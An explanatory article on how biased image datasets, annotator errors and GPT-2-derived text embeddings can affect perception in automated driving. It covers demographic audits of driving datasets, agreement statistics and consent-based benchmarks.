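# Bias in annotated image datasets and GPT-2 embeddings, and what it means for autonomous driving

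## How labelled images and text embeddings enter a driving system

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a person. Most of the software that interprets the road is built with machine learning rather than hand-written rules. To detect pedestrians, for example, engineers collect many pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians, and adjust a neural network until its output matches these marks, called annotations. More recently, engineers have added language models, which are networks trained on text, to describe a traffic scene or reason about what the car should do.

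Street images used for training show a particular city and season, and the people who happened to pass the camera. Web text used for training contains what its writers said about women, old people or foreigners. Bias is the general term in this field for the systematic distortions that result. Researchers often study bias in text using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, because anyone can download it and read its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words.

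### From the camera to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. A perception module detects and classifies the objects in the sensor data and estimates their positions and speeds. If an image shows a child stepping out from behind a parked van on a wet road at dusk, this module outputs a bounding box (a rectangle marking where the object lies in the image) with the class name "pedestrian". A prediction module forecasts the child's path over the next several seconds. A planning module then chooses a trajectory that slows the car, and a control layer turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

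In the basic version of this design, no stage after perception uses the original image. If perception doesn't draw a box around an object, the system makes no forecast for it, and the car may not slow down. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that later stages generally amplify the noise from perception.

Outside data enters this chain before the network has processed any street scenes. Developers usually start with a pretrained vision model, one that has already learned from a broad collection of images, and then fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on data for their task. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook that came out of a university seminar, stated that every leading vision model at the time began from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The starting points have since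 changed. *DRIFT* (2026) builds its motion planner on a front-camera network pretrained with V-JEPA, a method that learns from video without labels. Either way, what the car's network learns depends partly on images that were not taken for that car.

The labelled driving images come next, and the datasets vary widely in size and geographic coverage. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, compared six widely used sets. EuroCity Persons has about 171,000 annotated people from 31 cities in 12 European countries. KITTI, which they call by far the most widely used, has about 6,300 from Karlsruhe and its surroundings, so a detector trained only on KITTI has learned the class "pedestrian" from people in one part of Germany.

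The remaining route into a driving system is through a language model. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes two components side by side. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for quick reactions. A "Driving VLM", or vision-language model, handles scenes that need more interpretation. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both components feeding a shared decoder, whose outputs include driving actions and predictions about other road users. What a model learned from text can therefore affect how the car drives, but the decoder also receives information from the three kinds of sensor.

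### What an embedding is

Networks compute with numbers, so a word or an image has to become numbers first. An embedding is the list that stands for it. Suppose, with invented values and only three numbers per word, that "bicycle" is (2, 1, 0), "scooter" is (2, 2, 1) and "invoice" is (0, 1, 2). The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

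The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For "bicycle" and "scooter", the top is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 and the lengths are √5 and 3, which gives about 0.89. For "bicycle" and "invoice", the top is 1 and both lengths are √5, which gives 0.2. A value of 1 means two lists point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

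Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, and training sets their values. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up close together. This makes embeddings useful, but it can also make them biased. If a text collection repeatedly pairs one group of people with one trait, training can pull the words for that group and that trait together.

GPT-2 learned its embeddings by being trained "simply to predict the next word" in a large body of internet text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Surprisingly at the time, this training also taught it to answer questions about documents. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), it matched or beat three of four baseline systems at this task without using the roughly 127,000 training examples written for it. Because a model like this can do tasks it wasn't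 specifically trained for, it is an obvious one to reuse.

GPT-2 first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An input layer then looks up a stored embedding, a list of numbers, for each token, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In the small version, twelve further layers revise each token's embedding using the tokens before it, which produces contextual embeddings. To extract one, a researcher feeds in a sentence, picks a layer, and copies the numbers at the word's position. Because GPT-2 works only from left to right, the embedding for "driver" in "the driver braked" contains nothing about the braking.

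Cosine similarities between GPT-2 embeddings can be misleading. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity in each layer between embeddings of the same word in different sentences, and between embeddings of randomly chosen words. Two random words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine of 0.95 between "woman" and "nurse" in the last layer would therefore not be evidence of bias. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of each layer's random-word average. With that correction, a single fixed embedding could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual embeddings, on average. A word therefore has no single GPT-2 embedding, and a claim about bias in its embeddings has to include the layer and the sentences used.

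### Joining GPT-2 to pictures

GPT-2 takes only text, but it has been easy to attach to images by converting them into the form it uses for words. *ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021) starts with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on more than 400 million images with accompanying text so that matching images and texts get similar embeddings. A small "mapping network" converts CLIP's embedding of an image into a handful of lists of numbers, each the same size as a GPT-2 word embedding. These lists are placed before the caption, as if they were its opening words, and GPT-2 generates the caption one token at a time.

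Mokady and colleagues trained two versions of their captioning model, one that fine-tuned GPT-2 and one that kept it frozen. The two performed about equally well on the nocaps benchmark. On Conceptual Captions, a larger and more varied set, the fine-tuned version scored 87 and the frozen one 72 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a machine's caption matches human ones. The frozen version matters for bias because it retains whatever GPT-2 absorbed from the web. For one sample image, the human caption mentions a young girl and a candle. The frozen version also produced "a young girl", while the fine-tuned one produced "a woman". One image is not enough to judge either design, but it shows that a caption can describe a child as an adult and still read plausibly.

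A street scene needs a more detailed description than one caption per image. *OLIVE* (Ossowski and Hu, 2024) presents a model that answers questions about individual objects. A frozen CLIP network splits the image into patches and computes an embedding for each. A mask, drawn by a person or a segmentation tool, selects the patches that the object covers, and a small trainable encoder compresses them into a single embedding of the right size for a language model. This embedding replaces a placeholder token in the user's question. Either Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, or GPT-2, with 124 million, can serve as the language model that answers.

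The choice between GPT-2 and Llama 2 made almost no difference to accuracy. When given the true outline of each object in COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the GPT-2 version named 76.6% of the objects correctly and the Llama 2 version named 76.8%. The GPT-2 version was slightly better at describing objects. Based on these scores alone, a developer would have good reason to choose GPT-2, which is a fiftieth the size of Llama 2.

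Ossowski and Hu warn that OLIVE may inherit social biases or toxicity from either language model, and that it may need further testing for impartiality before wide deployment. They note that Llama 2, at least, had extensive training on human feedback meant to reduce such behaviour. Their experiments don't measure social bias, so the warning is untested. They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, the COCO images they used contain no such biases. That conclusion seems hasty, because a set of inoffensive pictures can still leave people out.

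Some of OLIVE's other failures would matter in a driving system. The model makes mistakes on partly hidden objects, which Ossowski and Hu suspect were missing from the training data, and it gets the colours of clothing wrong. An object's embedding also includes information about its surroundings. In one example, the description mentioned a cow that was entirely outside the selected patches. The background could affect descriptions of people in the same way.

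### How far GPT-2 is used in driving

Labelled images and text embeddings enter driving systems only to a limited extent. OLIVE is a general image model, and its experiments include no driving task. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (Mallick, Geiger and Kelava, 2026), a report from Bosch and the University of Tübingen based on a 2024 master's thesis, describes the most direct use. It joins GPT-2 to a video network to describe what a car does and why, using BDD-X, a set of 77 hours of annotated driving video. The combined model had already learned to caption general video, but it captioned driving video poorly, with a CIDEr score of 3.9. Fine-tuning on BDD-X raised the score to 105.9. The model only writes captions and does not control the car.

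Other driving work uses GPT-2's architecture but not its vocabulary. Hamdan and Güney (2024), in *CarFormer*, adapted the architecture into a planner for a driving simulator, but its tokens represent speed, traffic lights, the route and nearby objects. There is no obvious way for associations between English words to enter such a system. *Generalizing Motion Planners with Mixture of Experts for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes another planner, whose GPT-2 backbone was replaced with a newer type.

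The language models that plan or explain driving are larger successors to GPT-2. *GPT-Driver* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write out a car's future positions as text, and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) does the same task with the open Qwen3 models. The catalogue of driving models that Hu and colleagues compiled includes many that use LLaMA, Vicuna and Qwen, and a few that use Gemini and GPT-4. None of this work uses GPT-2's word embeddings to steer a car on a public road. Results about GPT-2 are evidence of how a text-trained model can acquire associations, but researchers have to test its successors to find out whether they have the same ones.

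### Four sources of bias

Bias can get into such a system in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that categories with few training examples are harder for a model to learn. A detector trained on thousands of adults but only a handful of wheelchair users would probably be worse at recognising wheelchair users.

*How people label it.* An annotator has to draw a box around each object and name it. The same researchers warn that attributes such as age and skin tone depend on subjective perception, and that annotators bring their own biases, some unconscious. Adding more images labelled by the same annotators would repeat those biases.

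Ossowski and Hu warn about associations inherited from text. These associations can affect a description of a street even if the street images are balanced and every label is correct.

*What the training objective rewards.* Suppose that 5 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians use wheelchairs. A detector that misses all five and finds everyone else has found 99.5% of pedestrians, and a training procedure that counts every box equally penalises those misses only slightly. Mallick and colleagues saw a mild form of this during fine-tuning, when their model learned the most frequent outputs first and the detail only in the last rounds. The objective can also reward the wrong thing. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that perception modules may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. For example, a plain detection score can give missing a distant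 person on the pavement the same weight as missing a child in the lane. This is one argument for "end-to-end" systems, whose developers train the parts together around the final driving behaviour, although training this way does not change who is in the data.

"Bias" also has two meanings here. Statistical bias in a dataset is a systematic difference between the dataset and the world in which the model will operate. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model represents or treats groups of people. A dataset filmed only in dry weather is statistically biased, whether or not the resulting model treats any group worse. A dataset could also match the street exactly, with wheelchair users as rare in the images as they are outside, and still produce a detector that misses them more often than other people. Making a dataset more representative therefore does not guarantee equal treatment,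 which may require more of a developer.

### Why errors cost more on the road

Darkness, weather, blur, obstructions and sensor faults regularly degrade a driving system's input, and the training data only partly reflects these conditions. Of the six datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues compared, three contain only dry daytime scenes, and only one includes snow. Many of the people in these datasets are also small in the frame, and preliminary evidence suggests that annotators disagree more about attributes such as skin tone when the image is small. Poor visibility can therefore make the labels less reliable as well as degrade the detector's input.

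When a photo search misses a picture of a child, the user can scroll on or try another word, but a car has less time to correct a miss. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as saying that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 14 metres a second, so if it detects a child half a second late, it has already travelled about 7 metres further.

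One missed detection usually does not cause a collision, because a car's cameras record many frames, and lidar and radar can detect a person the camera network missed. But the same network processes every frame, so if it has trouble detecting people from a particular group in one frame, it may well have trouble in the next, and repeated frames do little to correct the error. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that different groups of people could eventually have different rates of accident and injury as a result.

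## Who and what the image datasets contain

The simplest way to check a dataset for bias is to count what it contains, such as how many pictures come from each country or how many of the people pictured are children. A count reveals a bias only if there is something to compare it with. The ideal comparison would be the world itself, but *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) points out that measuring the visual world would require collecting another dataset, which could have its own biases. The paper compares datasets with one another instead.

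### Guessing the dataset

If two large image datasets were both fair samples of the visual world, it should be hard to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this on twelve datasets that were popular at the time, training a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each to identify the source of new images. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

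Some collections focused on city scenes and others on single objects, which partly explains the result without implying bias. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. Among the cars that were easiest to match to a collection, those from Caltech-101 tended to be in side view, ImageNet's were often racing cars, and LabelMe's often had small objects in front of them.

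A model trained on one of these collections learns its peculiarities. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six collections and scored them by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks real examples above false ones. The average score was 53.4% on new images from the same collection and 27.5% on images from the others. They suspected that the gap arose because collectors prefer certain scenes, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, labellers disagree about what to call things, and each collection has only a narrow sample of what is *not* a car. When they tested detectors against background images pooled from six collections, performance on three of the collections fell by about 20%. A pedestrian detector trained in one city could similarly mistake another city's signposts for pedestrians.

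Networks can still tell web collections apart, even though some have since grown to a billion images or more. Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network picked the right collection for 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection, and the network did no better than chance at telling which sample new images came from.

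Researchers disagree about what the network had learned. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy never fell below 68%, so they concluded that the network used more than technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these tests left one such trace in place. The collections' images differ in original size, and resizing them to one format leaves faint marks that depend on that size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures, 100 pixels square. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp, the collection in which that size is most common.

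Saleknia and Sabokrou then measured differences in content without training on the dataset names. They embedded each image with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, sorted the embeddings into three clusters, and checked how well the clusters matched the three collections. The match was 46.95%, not far above chance.

They are probably right that 84.7% overstates the difference in content, but their own clustering figure may understate it. Clustering finds the largest differences, and three collections could differ in important ways without forming three distinct clusters. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 embeddings reached 66.91%. The warning about image size matters for driving data because KITTI's images are 1240 by 376 pixels and those of EuroCity Persons are 2048 by 1024, so a network might separate the two without using what the images show.

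Whatever the right number is, it doesn't identify who or what is missing. To find that out, researchers have to count.

### Where the pictures come from

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated which countries the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images came from. Many vision models were first trained on ImageNet, and Open Images is a set of about 9 million web pictures. Neither dataset includes locations, so the researchers inferred the country from accompanying text and web addresses. This worked for about 2 million of the Open Images pictures and a smaller share of ImageNet. Of the pictures they could place, more than 32% in Open Images and around 45% in ImageNet came from the United States, compared with 1% of each set from China and about 2% from India. These pictures may not be typical of the rest, but only a very odd pattern of missing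 locations would reverse a gap that large.

Shankar and colleagues also checked whether the imbalance affected classifiers. They asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. When the researchers mapped which pixels had influenced the errors, the maps highlighted the man's face in every case they examined, even though his clothing would be the obvious explanation. A model trained on Open Images was confident about bridegrooms from the United States but much less consistent about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

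DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested whether accuracy varies with income as well as country. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, which records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. They ran five commercial recognition services and one publicly trained network on 117 kinds of object, and counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five guesses matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for items photographed in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems labelled soap from a home in Nepal as food.

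DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that ImageNet, COCO and Open Images contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to those regions' populations. The second is that collectors usually searched the web for pictures matching a list of English words. On the photo site Flickr, the same search gave visibly different results in Hindi and in English, so adding servers or English search terms would not fix the problem.

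The labels may also explain some of the gap. Dollar Street names some objects by what people use them for, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household can be a pot that keeps things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a relabelling of the collection that separates an object's function from its ordinary name. In one example, a straw mat was originally labelled "bed", so a system that correctly answered "mat" could be marked wrong. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators recorded how 14,000 Dollar Street images differ from typical examples in pose, size, style and how much of the object is hidden. Researchers can use these annotations to separate the effect of an unusual object from that of an awkward photograph.

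Although a self-driving car doesn't need to recognise soap, Shankar and colleagues expect similar differences between richer and poorer countries in pictures of transport. A vision network pretrained on one of these datasets starts with the same gaps.

### Six driving datasets

Driving datasets are narrower still, because they cover only streets where someone has driven a camera. Fernández Llorca and colleagues audited these datasets in work from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Five annotators labelled more than 90,000 people by age, sex, skin tone, means of transport and whether they were part of a group, and more than 50,000 vehicles by type and colour.

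Most people in street images are too small for this. The six datasets have about 507,000 annotated people. Earlier work on skin tone had used only bounding boxes with an area above 10,000 pixels, which would have left fewer than 70,000 people, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues lowered the threshold to 6,000 pixels, roughly a box 55 pixels wide and 110 high. That still excluded almost four in five of the people, and about nine in ten in BDD100K, whose images have a lower resolution. For vehicles they set the threshold at 8,000 pixels, which left far more than the 50,000 they needed.

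The threshold probably makes children look rarer than they are. At the same distance from the camera, a child two-thirds as tall as an adult and with the same proportions has a box with four-ninths of the area. Because a box's area shrinks with the square of the distance, the child has to be a third closer to pass the threshold. The researchers also told annotators to choose "kid" only for people who were clearly children, up to about 12 years old, so many teenagers were presumably labeled as adults.

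The table shows the recording conditions and the share of labelled people in three groups.

| Dataset | Countries | Lighting | Weather | Children | Wheelchair users | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Germany | day | dry | 2.71% | 0% | 2.06% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | China | day | dry | 0.32% | 0% | 0.68% |
| CityPersons | 3, mostly Germany | day | dry | 2.34% | 0.05% | 3.06% |
| EuroCity Persons | 12 in Europe | day, night | dry, wet | 1.32% | 0.09% | 1.94% |
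| BDD100K | United States | day, night | dry, wet | 0.94% | 0.08% | 11.84% |
| nuImages | United States, Singapore | day, night | dry, wet, snow | 0.95% | 0.04% | 18.01% |

Only about 1% of the people were children. Multiplying the percentages for wheelchair users by the planned sample sizes gives roughly 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people. The number of individuals may be lower. In nuImages, the annotation tool copied a person's labels from one frame to the others in the sequence, so some of its ten or so wheelchair users could be the same person in different frames. Users of electric scooters and similar devices made up less than 0.5% of every dataset.

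Dark skin was common only in the two datasets with American streets. These figures are less certain, partly because annotators agreed less about skin tone than about age, and partly because they often chose "unknown". They did so for a third of the people in EuroCity Persons and almost half in Tsinghua-Daimler, which consists mostly of cyclists in winter clothes. Without the unknowns, the share with dark skin rises to about 17% in BDD100K and 21% in nuImages, but only to 3% in EuroCity Persons. The unknowns therefore don't explain the difference between the American and European streets, unless annotators found dark skin much harder to classify in the European images.

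Men outnumbered women in every dataset, making up 43% to 63% of the people, while women made up 26% to 34% and most of the rest were unknown. The gap tended to be wider in datasets where annotators could tell men from women more often, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues suspect that the real gap in the other datasets is larger than the recorded one. They didn't count old people, because it is hard to tell an old adult from a younger one in a small image. This omission is significant because they cite evidence that older pedestrians behave differently.

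Cars made up more than 85% of the vehicles in the KITTI and BDD100K samples and 63% of those in the nuImages sample. Motorcycles made up about 5% in nuImages and 0.34% in BDD100K, and the KITTI sample had none.

### How many examples 1% leaves

Whether 1% underrepresents children depends on how many children use those streets, which the audit's labels don't measure. A detector also needs enough examples of children to learn from, and at 1% there appear to be too few.

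Take a set of 20,000 people, 1% of them children. The audit doesn't give separate shares for night and rain, so suppose that 20% of the people appear at night and 10% in rain, and that children are as common in those conditions as in any other:

- children in total: 20,000 × 0.01 = 200
- children at night: 200 × 0.20 = 40
- children in rain: 200 × 0.10 = 20
- children at night in rain: 200 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 4

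The last line also assumes that rain is equally likely by day and by night. The estimate of forty is probably too high, because fewer children are out after dark. At the rate in the audit, the same set would contain about 13 wheelchair users, two or three of them at night.

Testing is harder still, because the test set would contain too few children at night to tell a good detector from a mediocre one. If a developer sets aside a fifth of the images for testing, they will include only eight children at night, and a single missed child will change the measured miss rate by 12.5 percentage points.

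Searching for rare cases would be more efficient than collecting more of the same footage. At these rates, a developer who wanted 1,000 examples of children at night would need 500,000 annotated people, about as many as all six datasets contain together.

### A test set built with consent

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, recruited people for their dataset rather than relying on photographs that happened to include them. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. About 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% of those in COCO.

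Everyone in the pictures agreed to the use of their images, and can withdraw later and keep the payment. The median payment was twelve times the local minimum wage. People reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, which avoids the guesswork in the driving audit. Annotators outlined bodies and faces and marked 33 points on each person, such as the nose and the right hip. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders who hadn't agreed to appear.

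Xiang and colleagues paid almost $308,500 for the 28,703 images collected for FHIBE, and about $450,000 more for checks, legal work and a data platform. They kept a little over a third of the images, so each one in the final set cost roughly $74, not counting their own staff's time. That price is affordable for testing but far too high for training a large model. Sony AI, which built FHIBE, also prohibits training on it, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

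Other dataset builders have run into the same limits. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 of them for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*. One had found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Another said that collecting pictures in remote regions might mean handing out smartphones first. Some had settled for small test sets because they couldn't make a training set both fair and large enough to be useful.

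FHIBE is not balanced either. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that the team planned to include roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. The final set overrepresents young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and underrepresents older people. The team excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four American states, and required everyone to pass a short English test.

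Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the person who submitted each one was not the person in it. This made the dataset less balanced, because the removed images were more likely to show older and lighter-skinned people, two groups that ended up underrepresented. The data suppliers had offered more money for people who were hard to find, and the researchers speculate that this attracted impostors.

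FHIBE can't be used to test how well a car's detector finds children or wheelchair users, because all its subjects are adults and disability information is available only as totals. The people in its images also tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which is not where they usually appear in a car's camera footage.

It has still produced useful results. Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, including finding people, finding faces and matching two pictures of the same person. Models more often worked best for groups of people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and more often worked worst for groups of people who were over 50, had darker skin or had African ancestry. But the pattern varied by model. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on a group of women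 of African ancestry and worst on a group of men of European ancestry.

They also found that CLIP, the image network that some captioning systems have combined with GPT-2, was more likely to classify a scene as rural if the person in it had African or Asian ancestry. Counting the people in a street dataset would not reveal an association like this.

### What a count leaves open

The figures for children and people with dark skin are a reason to check which people a detector misses, but predicting this from the figures can go wrong in two ways.

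A skewed dataset doesn't always produce a skewed model. Shankar and colleagues found that a classifier's scores for some image classes were similar across countries, even though almost a third of the training images with known locations came from one country. If a class looks similar everywhere, a model may not need many local examples to learn it.

Equal numbers of training examples don't guarantee equal performance. In their car experiment, Torralba and Efros trained every classifier on 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without. When each was tested on its own dataset, the Caltech-101 classifier had an average precision of 96.9% and the SUN09 classifier had 28.2%. Caltech-101 consists of pictures of single objects, while SUN09 consists of whole scenes. Children, like the cars in SUN09, are harder to detect. They appear smaller than adults at the same distance, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues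 note that detectors are known to do worse on small figures. A dataset with as many children as adults might still produce a detector that misses more children than adults.

FHIBE's detailed labels show that group totals can be misleading. Face detectors were less accurate for men than for women, and for RetinaFace, Xiang and colleagues traced part of the gap to baldness. Collecting more pictures of men with a full head of hair would do little to reduce that part of the gap. Face-matching models were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more. The researchers suggest making these models robust to changes in hairstyle, without collecting more pictures of women.

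Person detectors were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but for lighter-skinned people on FACET, an older test set whose subjects had not given consent. Xiang and colleagues found that the accuracy of one widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, depended on how much of the body was visible. Among images in which most of it was visible, they found no statistically significant difference between skin tones. Skin tone may still matter on a street, because the differences were in images of partly hidden people, and people on a street are often partly hidden. A comparison of groups therefore has to take pose and visibility into account.

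Counts also cover only the attributes that someone thought to label, a limitation that Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2023), in *GELDA*, call annotation "blind spots". The driving audit has no figures, for example, for people with walking frames or people lying in the road. Finding out whether a detector misses any of the labelled groups more often requires running it on pictures of them, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues planned as their next step.

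## Errors and stereotypes added by annotators

To measure how often a detector misses children, researchers need images in which the children are marked correctly. But annotators misread images, guess, and sometimes leave people out. Researchers measure these errors by giving several annotators the same images, or by relabelling an old dataset and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

### Five annotators, the same people

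Before dividing up the six driving datasets, Fernández Llorca and colleagues had all five annotators label a shared control set of about 5,400 people. To prepare, the annotators looked at the same images together on one screen, wrote their answers on paper, and discussed their differences until few remained. They could choose "unknown" if an image was unclear or if they felt they were relying on a stereotype.

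The annotators still often disagreed about sex. The disagreement rate ranged from 14% in nuImages to 42% in Tsinghua-Daimler, whose cyclists wore winter clothes. The researchers describe this rate as the chance that the five labels are not unanimous, but their other figures suggest it is closer to the chance that a given pair of annotators would disagree. Across the control set, about 40% of people did not get the same label from all five annotators.

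Most of these disagreements were about whether to assign a sex at all. For 3,617 people, every annotator chose either "male" or "female", and they disagreed on only 184 of them, about 5%. In a more typical disagreement, a person with a man's build stood at a shop window carrying a bag, with face and hair out of view. Three annotators assigned a sex and two chose "unclear".

Fernández Llorca and colleagues suspect that annotators mark women "unclear" more often than men. As evidence, they cite the smaller recorded gap in datasets with more "unclear" labels. But this seems to suggest the opposite, because marking more women "unclear" should make the recorded gap larger. The control set would allow a better test by showing whether, when some annotators chose "unclear" for a person, the others more often chose "female" or "male".

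### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look excellent when almost everyone has the same label. An annotator who marked every person "adult" without looking would agree with a careful colleague about 95% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several annotators, corrects for this:

k = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P, the observed agreement, is the share of annotator pairs who gave a person the same label, averaged over all the people. Five annotators make ten pairs. If four choose "adult" and one chooses "child", six of the ten pairs agree, and that person contributes 0.6 to the average. Pe is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. It is the sum of the squared proportions, so if 95% of the labels are "adult", that label alone contributes 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

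For age, the observed agreement was 94.69% and the chance agreement 90.90%:

k = (0.9469 − 0.9090) / (1 − 0.9090) = 0.0379 / 0.0910 ≈ 0.42

The annotators therefore achieved only 42% of the possible improvement over chance. The table compares four attributes.

| Attribute | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 94.69% | 90.90% | 0.42 |
| Skin tone | 73.54% | 48.13% | 0.49 |
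| Sex | 76.25% | 37.62% | 0.62 |
| Means of transport | 94.96% | 68.78% | 0.84 |

Annotators had far higher raw agreement on age than on sex, but kappa is lower for age because there are so few children. The control set contained about 64 children if they were as common there as in the rest of the audit. Annotators were split between "child" and "adult" on 50 people, not counting anyone whom an annotator marked "unknown". The audit's count of children, about 1% of people, could therefore be wrong by a large fraction.

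Kappa should also be interpreted with caution, because its value depends on how many labels there are and how evenly annotators use them. On Fleiss' scale, values from 0.40 to 0.75 are "fair to good", but Fernández Llorca and colleagues call that scale arbitrary.

Five annotators can share a prejudice, so high agreement doesn't show that a label is right. One dataset builder interviewed by Zhao and colleagues said that crowd workers regularly introduce gender biases. Another warned that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. Hiring a more varied group of annotators is complicated because labelling companies may refuse to disclose who their workers are, and asking about the relevant characteristics may be illegal in some countries.

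### Wrong labels in test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples where a trained network's prediction conflicted with the given label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

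By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In the ImageNet validation set, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or almost 6%. Experts also reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimated that the true rate was close to 20%. More than half of the problems in the unflagged sample involved pictures that fitted two labels, so many of these labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

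Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it drastically changed their ranking on the pictures whose original labels were clearly wrong. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes and reproduced them on new pictures.

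The way the pictures were chosen probably exaggerates this reversal. An algorithm used a ResNet-50 to flag likely errors in ImageNet, and a picture entered this group only if most workers preferred the algorithm's suggested label to the original. This favors ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and probably its smaller relative ResNet-18. However, a smaller network also beat a larger one from the same family on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the selection method doesn't easily explain that result.

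### People and vehicles without a box

In street scenes, annotators seldom give an object the wrong class name. They are more likely to miss it altogether.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) built a tool called Fixy to search for such omissions, described in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*. Fixy runs a lidar detector over a recorded scene and looks for objects that the detector tracks across frames but no annotator has boxed. It then ranks these objects by how plausible their size and speed are, based on earlier labels. For example, a truck-sized object moving at 2 metres a second would be plausible, but one moving at 300 miles an hour would not.

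The researchers found missed objects in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset, although a leading commercial vendor had labelled the scenes. In one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data, an exhaustive check found 24 missed objects, 18 of which were among Fixy's highest-ranked suggestions. Annotators and the organisation's first audit also missed a motorcycle that was close to the car and visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

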